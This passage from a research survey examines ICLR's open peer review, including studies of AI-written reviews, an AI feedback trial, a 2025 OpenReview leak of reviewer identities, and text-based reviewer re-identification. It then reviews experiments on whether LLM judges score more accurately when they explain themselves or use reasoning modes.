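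### What outsiders have found in the reviews

Publishing every review lets other people study the reviewers. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, analysed the reviews of 5,527 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. At the time, many authors were complaining about inexperienced reviewers, and 47% of the 2020 reviewers had not published in the relevant area. Reviewers who rated their own confidence lowest gave higher scores than the most confident reviewers. From 2017 to 2019, their average scores were 5.7 and 5.0 out of 10, respectively. In 2020, when ICLR used a different set of scores, the averages were 4.7 and 3.7.

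Wang and colleagues also concluded, less convincingly, that bringing in more inexperienced reviewers had not increased disagreement. One of their measures adds up the differences in scores across all the papers that two groups both reviewed, without dividing by the number of papers, so a small group will look close to every other group because it shares few papers with them. Another measure did show more disagreement in 2020. But because the reviews are public and the researchers released their code, anyone can redo the analysis.

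In the same study, most reviews with a score above 6 had no criticism of novelty, motivation or presentation, but many still found faults in the experiments or in the discussion of earlier work. Reviewers may care more about novelty than about experiments. Or they may describe an idea more warmly because they already like the paper, and justify their verdict afterwards. It is easier to learn from published reviews which reasons accompany a verdict than which ones caused it.

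#### Do famous authors get better scores?

ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post their papers on a public website before reviewing starts, so reviewers can look them up. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared papers posted in advance with other papers, using more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. It placed authors' institutions on a ten-step scale of prestige. Each step up in prestige added about 0.07 points to the score of a paper posted in advance and 0.05 to the score of other papers, where scores range from 0 to 10.

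If the extra 0.02 points per step comes from reviewers recognising the authors, recognition adds about 0.2 points between the bottom and the top of the scale. That is small, but Zhao and colleagues found that reputation mattered most for borderline papers, where a small difference can decide the outcome. The difference was statistically significant when they averaged the prestige of all the authors (p = 0.008) but not when they used only the first author's (p = 0.31).

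Other explanations are possible because authors choose whether to post early. Researchers at famous institutions might post only their best papers early. Zhao and colleagues asked five language models to score the same 600 papers with different descriptions of the author. Four of the models gave scores 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a famous researcher rather than a little-known one. This is good evidence that those models are biased, but only weak evidence that people are.

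#### Counting reviews written by AI

In November 2025 several ICLR authors complained of receiving AI-written reviews, and Graham Neubig offered a bounty for an analysis. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 15,899 of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. It found signs of AI use, including light editing, in more than half of all reviews. Anyone could do this analysis because ICLR had put the reviews online.

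Pangram sells AI-detection software, so it has an interest in the result. But Emi ran a sensible check by testing the software on ICLR reviews from 2022. It labelled none fully AI-generated and only about one in 10,000 heavily edited by AI. This suggests that few of the 15,899 flagged reviews were false alarms, unless people's own writing has since grown more like AI text. The check doesn't show how many AI-written reviews the software missed.

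The AI-written reviews were longer and gave higher scores. Emi argues that reviewers must be handing over their judgement to AI as well as their writing, because otherwise the scores would be the same. This is plausible, but reviewers who turn to AI may also be less confident, and Wang and colleagues found that less confident reviewers were already more generous. A better test would compare reviews of the same papers, as *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) does with about 9,000 papers that each received one review written by a person and one by AI.

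A fully AI-written review is a serious problem for readers who want to know what decided the verdict. Its criticisms may be sound, but the reviewer may not have had them in mind when choosing a score, and may not even have read the paper. About 39% of the people Rao and colleagues surveyed thought that open reviewing discouraged such reviews, and 11% thought it encouraged them. Still, a fifth of ICLR's reviews were fully AI-written, even though area chairs could see the reviewers' names and reviewers therefore had a reputation to protect. Without a similar count from a closed conference, we can't tell whether publication reduced the number.

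ICLR required reviewers to disclose their use of AI, and in response to the complaints it set out further steps to enforce its rules. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs treated the flag as one sign of a poor review. ICLR did not penalise reviewers automatically, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer might have used AI only to improve the wording of a sound judgement. A closed conference could have run the same detectors on its private reviews, but outsiders could not have checked whether it had a problem with AI-generated reviews.

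### Improving reviews before anyone reads them

The year before, ICLR had used AI to improve reviews, in a much larger experiment than the ones at medical journals. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews for ICLR 2025 to receive automated feedback. An hour after a reviewer posted a review, a system built from five copies of a language model could send private suggestions. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and the papers' authors and area chairs never saw them.

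For example, one reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system flagged that the paper already gave results for one version of Llama and prompted the reviewer to say whether they wanted something else. The reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer version and a particular dataset, so the authors could tell exactly what to do.

Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their reports, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Selecting a review for feedback made it about 14 words longer on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues picked these pairs from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The 89% figure therefore applies to reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions,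 and most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing.

The feedback also lengthened the discussion, with authors' replies 6% longer and reviewers' answers to them 5.5% longer. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Average scores didn't change noticeably either.

The trial is good evidence that a well-timed prompt can make written reasons more specific, which should make them easier to inspect. It is much weaker evidence on accuracy. The system rarely commented on misunderstandings, because its designers let it do so only when it could quote a passage proving the reviewer wrong. As in the journal trials, nobody can tell whether the decisions improved.

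The trial didn't test publication, because ICLR published the reviews in both groups. But it suggests why an audience alone might do little. Telling BMJ reviewers that the public might read their reports gave them a reason to try harder, but didn't show them what was wrong with a particular comment. ICLR's system pointed out problems in particular comments without giving reviewers an added reason to try harder.

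### When reviewers lose their anonymity

About a third of the people surveyed by Rao and colleagues feared that someone could identify them from a published review. Three months later, in November 2025, a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR says it learned of the bug on the morning of 27 November and that OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, 45% of the total, and was circulating them online.

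Outsiders harassed and threatened reviewers and offered some of them bribes. One user named the reviewers of 600 papers in public comments. ICLR also heard that people might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November, so it could not be sure which scores had changed for honest reasons. It froze the discussion, gave every paper a new area chair and restored all reviews and scores to their state before the discussion. Zhao and colleagues describe the ICLR 2026 scores they analysed as final scores after discussion, but because of this reset, those scores are probably the reviewers' first ones.

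The bug also affected conferences that were not fully open. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* confirms that it exposed people involved in reviewing at many conferences. According to the *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), the effect on ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language research, was very minor because its reviewers had nearly finished.

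The leak is therefore mainly an argument for better security at any institution that stores reviewers' names. ICLR's openness probably made the leak worse, since the attacker could post the names beside the reviews on the public comment pages. The threats also show that reviewers have good reason to want anonymity. ICLR later reported that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to previous years, so the new area chairs seem to have coped.

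#### Identifying a reviewer from the text

A more lasting problem is that published text may reveal who reviewers are even when no system fails. Large conferences often require authors to review, so an anonymous reviewer probably has a paper in the same archive, along with replies to its reviewers. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) describes a program that tries to match a review to a paper by the same person. The program looks for shared technical vocabulary and habits of style, such as hedges and punctuation, and then a language model reads and reranks the 20 best candidates.

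Wang and Luo checked the accuracy of the matches using 298 signed reviews from F1000, a journal publisher, with the names removed. The program compared each review with a pool of papers from the same broad area, typically about 414. It ranked the reviewer's own paper first 34.6% of the time and in the top ten 63.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 5.3% for random guessing. With a stronger language model, it ranked the right paper first 56.4% of the time.

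A correct match identifies a paper, which may have several authors, so it narrows the search but doesn't always identify the reviewer. The test was also easier than the real task in some ways. The right paper was always in the pool, whereas some conference reviewers haven't submitted anything, and a conference of ICLR's size may have many more plausible papers. But someone with a grudge may already suspect a few people and need only a hint. Rewriting the review with AI hid some of the stylistic clues, but the program could still find matches.

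This risk depends on the release policy. A fully open conference publishes the papers and replies of everyone who submits, so even reviewers whose papers were rejected are exposed to matching. A partially open conference protects most of those reviewers by default. Conferences could reduce the risk further by withholding authors' replies, which contain much of the writing the program compares. But readers need those replies to judge whether a criticism was fair, just as GPT-5 needed them to distinguish a reviewer's mistake from a fault the authors had since corrected.

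## Does asking a model judge to explain itself first make its verdicts more accurate?

Liu had to compare judges who wrote their reasons first with different judges who did not. Researchers who study model judges can give one model the same item twice, asking for an explanation before the verdict in one run and for the verdict alone in the other. The model has no memory of the first run during the second, and researchers can repeat the comparison thousands of times for a few dollars.

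Even so, the results have been mixed from the start. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a standard set of questions for testing chatbots, gave preliminary evidence that step-by-step explanations help model judges. In 2024, *ReIFE*, a comparison of many judging methods, found that they could hurt. Both papers concern explanations that the prompt asks for. Some newer models reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, which raises separate questions.

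### Two ways to read a score

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a template for pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one piece of work alone. The template has a line for step-by-step reasoning, followed by a line for a score from 1 to 10. Researchers also use a format between pointwise and pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two pieces at once but gives each its own score.

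A model produces a score as it does any other text, by computing a probability for each possible next piece. When it reaches the score, it therefore gives every number on the scale a probability. Most researchers use only the most likely number. The alternative is to average all the numbers, weighting each by its probability.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two short stories rated from 1 to 5. The likeliest score is 5 for both, so they tie, but the averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so story A wins. These made-up probabilities would give that result:

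| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 36% | 5 | 3.84 |
| Story B | 18% | 15% | 15% | 22% | 30% | 5 | 3.31 |

Story A's average score is 1 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.36 = 3.84. A researcher who looks only at the most likely score would miss Story B's 18% chance of getting the lowest score.

Ties like this are common. Wang and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 questions that each come with two answers, one of them labelled as better. A judge earns one point for picking the better answer and half a point for a tie. When OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 9 without explaining itself, the likeliest scores tied on 17% of the pairs. On those pairs, the average was higher for the right answer 72% of the time, which should add about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage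 points, to accuracy. Using averages actually raised accuracy by 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%, so breaking ties explains nearly all of the gain. On a finer scale from 1 to 99, the accuracy of the likeliest score fell to 81.7%.

A yes-or-no verdict loses even more information, because a judge that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer "yes", as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out. Single scores are also unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times, with some randomness in the wording, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. Averaging scores by their probabilities requires access to those probabilities, which companies may restrict. A researcher without access can ask the same question many times and average the answers, but this costs more.

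### Four judges, with and without explanations

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three smaller, publicly downloadable models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specially for judging. The models were told to give either a brief explanation and then a score, or a score alone. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs in which the better answer got the higher pointwise score.

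| Judge | Likeliest score, explained | Likeliest score, bare | Average score, explained | Average score, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Dropping the explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average when the researchers averaged the judge's possible scores, but by only 1.4 points when they used the likeliest score. Most people who tested explanations used the likeliest score, so they would have found almost no effect overall and a small benefit from explanations for GPT-4o.

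When the researchers averaged the scores, judges did better without explanations in 30 of 40 comparisons across both scoring formats, four categories of RewardBench items and MT-Bench. Most of those results came from the small models, which did better without explanations in 24 of their 30 comparisons. GPT-4o did better without explanations in six of its ten comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three, and its differences were mostly under a point. The 40 comparisons reuse the same four models and the same items, so they aren't 40 separate pieces of evidence.

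Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one explanation prompt for each format and did not try to improve it. A better prompt might have produced more useful explanations.

### Why an explanation can cost information

Explanations made the judges' scores less spread out in every comparison that Wang and colleagues report. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench averaged 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without, or about 0.3 and 0.8 points on the original nine-point scale.

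They suggest that explaining first commits the judge to one line of reasoning, so its score no longer reflects its earlier uncertainty. Suppose a judge scoring an essay from 1 to 9 has a 60% chance of writing an explanation that praises the argument, which would lead to an 8, and a 40% chance of writing one that points out a missing source, which would lead to a 3. The average score would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. But the judge writes only one explanation. In this experiment it always continued with the most likely next piece of text, so it would probably praise the argument and give an 8 with little sign of doubt. If the judge scores the essay immediately, the probabilities it gives to each score may still reflect both possibilities.

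Liu's human judges, by contrast, were less confident when they wrote their reasons first. One possible reason is that they had to set out both sides' cases, whereas a model that briefly explains a score can make just one. Nobody has tested this directly, and a judge's reported confidence isn't the same as the spread of a model's scores.

A researcher can recover some of the lost doubt by having the judge write many explanations, each followed by a score, and averaging the scores. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the strongest model judges write long critiques and sample them many times. Developers who train other models with such judges use a large share of their computing budget to run them. According to the same paper, probabilities taken directly from a judge's next word are badly overconfident, so a score given without an explanation can still show too little doubt.

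### Choosing between two answers

The results change when the judge must name the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Here is the accuracy of the same four judges when choosing, with each judge seeing the answers in both orders and the researchers averaging its probabilities:

| Judge | RewardBench, explained | RewardBench, bare | MT-Bench, explained | MT-Bench, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
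| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7 | 48.8 | 75.4 | 33.4 |

All three small models needed the explanation. Without it, Prometheus scored below the 50% expected from a coin toss on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two texts at once is harder for a model, so reasoning helps a weak judge more than the lost spread hurts it. Scoring both answers in one prompt seems to substitute for the explanation, because the two scores are themselves an intermediate step.

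Whether an explanation helps depends on the judging format, not only on the kind of item. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, Llama chose the better answer 78.3% of the time with an explanation and 64.6% without. When it scored the answers one at a time, the figures were 70.2% with an explanation and 81.9% without. Explaining therefore raised accuracy by about 14 points in one format and lowered it by about 12 in the other. Llama's best overall result on RewardBench came from scoring answers separately with no explanation, so even a model that chooses better when it explains itself may do better still that way.

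GPT-4o also did better without intermediate steps when it ranked whole lists of answers. On the RM-Bench benchmark, it put 69.9% of pairs in the right order when it wrote the ranking straight away, and 62.4% when it first compared the answers two at a time. But the rankings it wrote straight away also depended most on the order in which the prompt listed the answers.

### Tests on newer models

Wang and colleagues' judges date from 2023 and 2024. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges in spring 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges chose between two answers or called a tie. Soumik compared a minimal prompt with one that required explicit step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The minimal prompt also asked for some reasoning, so this isn't a clean test of explanation against no explanation.

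Soumik used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench, minimal | MT-Bench, step by step | LLMBar, minimal | LLMBar, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 87.0 |
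| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 66.5 | 70.5 |

Step-by-step analysis never lowered a judge's score, but the gain was large only for Claude. On MT-Bench it corrected 62 of Claude's verdicts and made 33 correct ones wrong. Much of the gain may have come from Claude calling fewer ties. Soumik reports that it called 98 ties out of 400 with the minimal prompt and only 14 with step-by-step analysis. If it called ties as often on LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong, then simply picking a winner would have raised its score a good deal.

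Step-by-step analysis also reduced one bias while increasing another. Soumik gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and lists. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the formatted version, but less so after step-by-step analysis. When one answer was just a padded version of the other, however, four of the five judges leaned further towards the longer one after the analysis. This second test used only 50 pairs, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

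#### Consistency without right answers

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges without labels by checking whether they contradict themselves. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had every judge compare every pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. If a judge picks the answer shown first both times, at least one verdict must be wrong. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set, and from one capable model, with only slight differences, in the hard set.

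The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that forbade any explanation. These are the percentages of pairs on which some of the 13 judges were inconsistent:

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, bare | Hard, explained | Hard, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
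| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

Without explanations, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set and 7 of 13 on the hard set. GPT-5 Chat hardly changed on either set. Feng and colleagues conclude that explanations act as a sanity check when one answer is plainly better. On close calls, they conclude that weaker models depend on explanations, while a few strong ones do as well or better without them.

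The split is clearest on the mathematics questions. On the easy ones, 12 of the 13 judges were more consistent when they explained themselves, but on the hard ones, 9 were more consistent when they did not. A judge counts as consistent if it calls a tie whichever order the answers appear in, and six mathematics answers from one strong model may often be equally correct. Explaining might then lead the judge to choose between them based on a trivial difference that it would have ignored if it had given only a verdict.

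Consistency is only a rough guide to accuracy, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would never contradict itself. Feng and colleagues found that their more consistent judges also made fewer errors on benchmarks with labels, but this comparison between models doesn't show that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate. Some of the judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, reason before they answer, so forbidding a written explanation may have removed little of their reasoning.

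#### The strongest models

Nobody seems to have run a clean test of this kind on the strongest models of 2026. Researchers who use them as judges generally ask for an explanation without testing whether it helps. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and two other models grade students' mathematics, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judges including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both studies required every judge to give its reasoning.

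The closest thing to a test is Katz and Zamir's legal experiments, in which requiring reasons made little difference to the decisions of three language models. The experiments measured whether the decisions changed, not whether they were right. But if requiring reasons rarely changes verdicts, it can't make them much more accurate.

### Free-form and structured reasoning in mathematics

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 study, tested five models on grading mathematics, where explanations ought to help because a grader has to follow a proof step by step. It used two sets of competition problems whose solutions human experts had already graded. When the models reasoned without a set structure, their grades often became less consistent, and agreement with the human graders did not change significantly. When the prompt imposed a structure on the reasoning, agreement was often better than with no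 reasoning. The gain was largest for models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1.

*RealMath-Eval*, for example, uses a structured prompt that tells the judge to check the student's steps against a marking scheme, identify correct and incorrect reasoning, and only then add up a score. A free-form prompt asks the judge to think before grading but doesn't specify the steps.

The best approach in *Rethinking LLM Judges* was even simpler. It gave the judge a reference answer to compare with the student's solution. This ranked among the three best strategies for all five models and came first for three of them. More elaborate procedures, such as having several copies of a model debate the grade, did worse. A judge that cannot solve the problem may explain a wrong grade at length, and a reference answer supplies the solution that its explanation cannot.

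*Mixture of Graders*, a study of 13 grading strategies, reports that the best strategy for a given problem differed from the best overall strategy 76% of the time. This is weak evidence that each problem needs its own method, because luck alone would produce a similar figure. If all 13 strategies were equally good, the best overall strategy would still lose on 12 problems out of 13, or 92%. Better evidence comes from a small program that learned to pick a strategy for each problem using only the problem and the reference answer. It cut the squared grading error by up to 27.8% compared with the best single strategy.

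Having judges score separate criteria doesn't always help, either. When Soumik had judges score each answer on five criteria before choosing, Llama's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 66.5% to 58.5%, and the other judges' accuracy barely changed. RAND, an American research organisation, found that a single marking scheme worked better than more complex methods, and that splitting the grade into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches. Partial credit is particularly hard for judges. *RefGrader* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flagged incorrect proofs when it graded in one step, but struggled to decide how many marks a flawed proof deserved.

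Feng and colleagues found a structure that helped with general questions. The judge wrote its criteria once for each question, then applied them to every pair of answers. This reduced inconsistency by 16.1% on the hard set. Without fixed criteria, a judge might reward brevity in one comparison and detail in the next, and its explanation would sound reasonable both times.

The results of experiments on people are broadly similar. Chen and Libgober's survey respondents gained more from a structured exercise than from writing freely. For both people and models, the wording of the request seems to matter at least as much as the requirement to write something.

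### Before or after the score

The content of an explanation can improve a model's verdict only if the model writes the explanation first. Telling the model in the prompt that it will have to explain its score afterward could still affect the score, as accountability sometimes does with people.

There is little evidence on whether it matters in practice if the explanation comes before or after the verdict. Arize's *Evidence-Based Prompting Strategies for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a blog post from a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, mentions a controlled comparison that found little difference in accuracy between the two orders. It doesn't name the study, so this is weak evidence. Arize still recommends putting the explanation first, arguing that the score then depends on the reasoning. Soumik's step-by-step prompt put the analysis first, but Soumik's description of the minimal prompt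 doesn't specify an order, so Claude's improvement may come partly from the order and partly from the more thorough analysis.

A researcher who wants both the spread of scores and an explanation can ask for the score first, record the probabilities before any reasoning narrows them, and then let the model explain. But Wang and colleagues point out that the explanation will defend whichever score the model happened to give. In the example of the two stories, an explanation of story B's 5 would leave out whatever gave the story an 18% chance of a 1. Wang and colleagues suggest having the model write an explanation for each of several possible scores, but they did not test this.

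*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes that a model judge give a verdict, analyse it for signs of bias, and then reconsider. Because the analysis comes before the final verdict, it can still change the result. Court judges do something similar when they announce a tentative view and keep the right to change it while writing the opinion, as Posner did. In both cases, the judge may use the second look to defend the first view.

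### Which judgments gain, and which remain untested

Explanations help most when a judge would otherwise have to make a difficult comparison in one step. The clearest case is small models choosing between two answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 also became considerably more accurate on LLMBar, where the worse answer looks attractive at first. A structured explanation also seems to help with grading proofs, though a reference answer helps more reliably. For scoring answers one at a time, asking for only the score and averaging it was more accurate than asking for an explanation first for small models, and about as accurate for GPT-4o. It also costs less, but it gives readers no explanation of the score.

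An explanation can only help a judge weigh the points it mentions. Li and colleagues built pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error, then tested model judges on the pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had to explain every verdict, was right on 89.7% of these pairs but on only 59.2% of those where the error was an omission. Its explanations may have focused on what the answers contained, but the study didn't test the judges without explanations.

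Nearly all of these tests use items with an agreed answer. RewardBench labels one answer as better in every pair. Li and colleagues planted the errors in their test items, and the mathematics problems have reference solutions. For MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the 1,132 comparisons where the human judges were unanimous, leaving out the other 682. Using agreed answers makes sense for measuring accuracy, but courts and journals rely on judgment most when competent people disagree.

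On such items, an explanation could do harm that accuracy scores don't measure. Wang and colleagues also measured how far GPT-4o's probabilities were from the labels when it chose between two answers, penalising confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. GPT-4o always did best on this measure without an explanation. In Soumik's sample from MT-Bench, which kept the contested pairs, people had labelled 97 of 400 pairs as ties. With step-by-step analysis, Claude called only 14 ties, so it declared a winner on at least 83 pairs that people had called ties.

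## Do model judges trained to reason judge better?

Asking a model to explain its verdict changes the prompt but not the model. The model writes what usually follows such a request, often a short paragraph in favour of one answer. A reasoning model has had extra training through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Its developers give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, let it write out its working at length, and reward it when the final answer is right. The resulting chain of thought can run to thousands of words, in which the model often tests a step, finds a mistake and starts again.

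Training models to reason rewards them for solving problems, and judging someone else's solution may be a different skill. Some models can answer with reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the same judge in both modes.

### The same judge in two modes

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small Qwen 3 models. The judges picked the better of two answers from RewardBench and saw every pair in both orders. The researchers also tried to help the judges without having them reason, by adding seven solved examples, a strong model's own answer or a rubric (a written list of criteria) to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts and the amount of computation compared with the plain prompt for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

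| Judge | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning items | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 7.2 to 9.0 |
| Strong model's answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Reasoning switched on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

Reasoning added about 19 points on both hard chat and the reasoning items (mathematics and programming), and one point on easy chat, where the judge was already nearly always right.

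On safety items, where the question is often whether a model should have refused a request, the rubric did better than reasoning. It listed what a proper refusal contains and took points off for refusing harmless requests. This gave the judge a written policy to apply, which it couldn't have worked out by reasoning harder.

A model also has to be capable enough to benefit from reasoning. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 51.5% to 70.3% on the reasoning items, but it stayed below the 50% expected from a coin toss on hard chat and safety.

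Jayarao and colleagues then tried to mislead the 4-billion-parameter judge. They swapped the order of the answers, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, or said that one assistant volunteered at an animal shelter. Across six such tests, the share of verdicts that stayed the same rose from about 85% to 91% when reasoning was turned on. The judge was most easily misled when the researchers padded the worse answer, but reasoning still raised the share from 73.9% to 83.5%. In Soumik's test, by contrast, prompted analysis made four of five judges lean further towards the longer answer.

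#### Reasoning against a short explanation

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 3 judges with reasoning on and off. In both cases, the prompt told the judges to compare the answers and explain themselves before the verdict, so the judges without reasoning also wrote a short explanation. They still did worse. Reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion model, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion model. The gains were largest in mathematics and coding. They were small on safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes reasoning made the judge worse.

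Working out the answer to a question helps a model judge when it gets the answer right, but can hurt when it gets it wrong. One mathematics problem required counting how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The count is 8, because seven of the numbers are multiples of 7 and 49 contributes an extra 7. With reasoning off, the judge chose a response that had miscounted the 49, and praised its more detailed explanation. With reasoning on, the judge did the calculation itself and chose the other response. On a medical question about tuning forks, the judge was right without reasoning. With reasoning, it settled on the wrong option and marked down the better response for disagreeing.

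Reasoning also takes more computation. These judges used 6 to 19 times as many tokens, the pieces in which a model writes text. Jayarao and colleagues report a much smaller increase, probably because they counted arithmetic operations, which include the work of reading the prompt and both answers. Reasoning only about the pairs that need it would take less computation, but the models were no help in choosing those pairs. When Zhang and colleagues asked in advance whether a pair needed careful thought, the models said yes more than 99% of the time. A small separate program chose better. With a pair of Llama models, it matched the accuracy of always reasoning while using about 60% of the computation.

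### Translations and summaries

Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, tested judges on writing, where there is less to verify. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built from, and OpenAI's o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini, which they presumed to be its ordinary counterpart. The table shows how closely the judges' scores followed human scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Summaries and translations use different measures, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

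| Quality judged | DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o-mini (ordinary) | o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: agrees with the article | 0.331 | 0.565 | 0.430 | 0.242 |
| Summary: coherence | 0.462 | 0.381 | 0.321 | 0.482 |
| Summary: relevance | 0.446 | 0.303 | 0.370 | 0.311 |
| Summary: fluency | 0.356 | 0.157 | 0.263 | 0.311 |
| Translation: English to German | 0.490 | 0.364 | 0.410 | 0.577 |
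| Translation: Hebrew to English | 0.394 | 0.398 | 0.435 | 0.421 |
| Translation: Chinese to English | 0.512 | 0.441 | 0.487 | 0.568 |

R1 did worse than V3 at judging five of the seven qualities. It was much better at judging whether a summary agreed with its article, the most checkable of the seven, but o3-mini was much worse than GPT-4o-mini at the same task. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably help, even when there is something to check. When judging translations between English and German, o3-mini improved steadily as the researchers raised its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

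The translation prompt told every model to find and grade the errors before scoring, so even the ordinary models worked in steps. Training to reason may therefore have added less. The DeepSeek comparison is more trustworthy than the OpenAI one because nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini are related.

### Larger and newer models

Reasoning seems to help larger judges less. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges that handle images as well as text. Reasoning clearly helped the models with about 8 billion parameters. It made no significant difference to one model with about 30 billion, while another of that size got better on reasoning questions but slightly worse on open-ended ones.

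Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model judged 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. Lowering the reasoning effort from default to low changed accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points and didn't make the judges noticeably more lenient.

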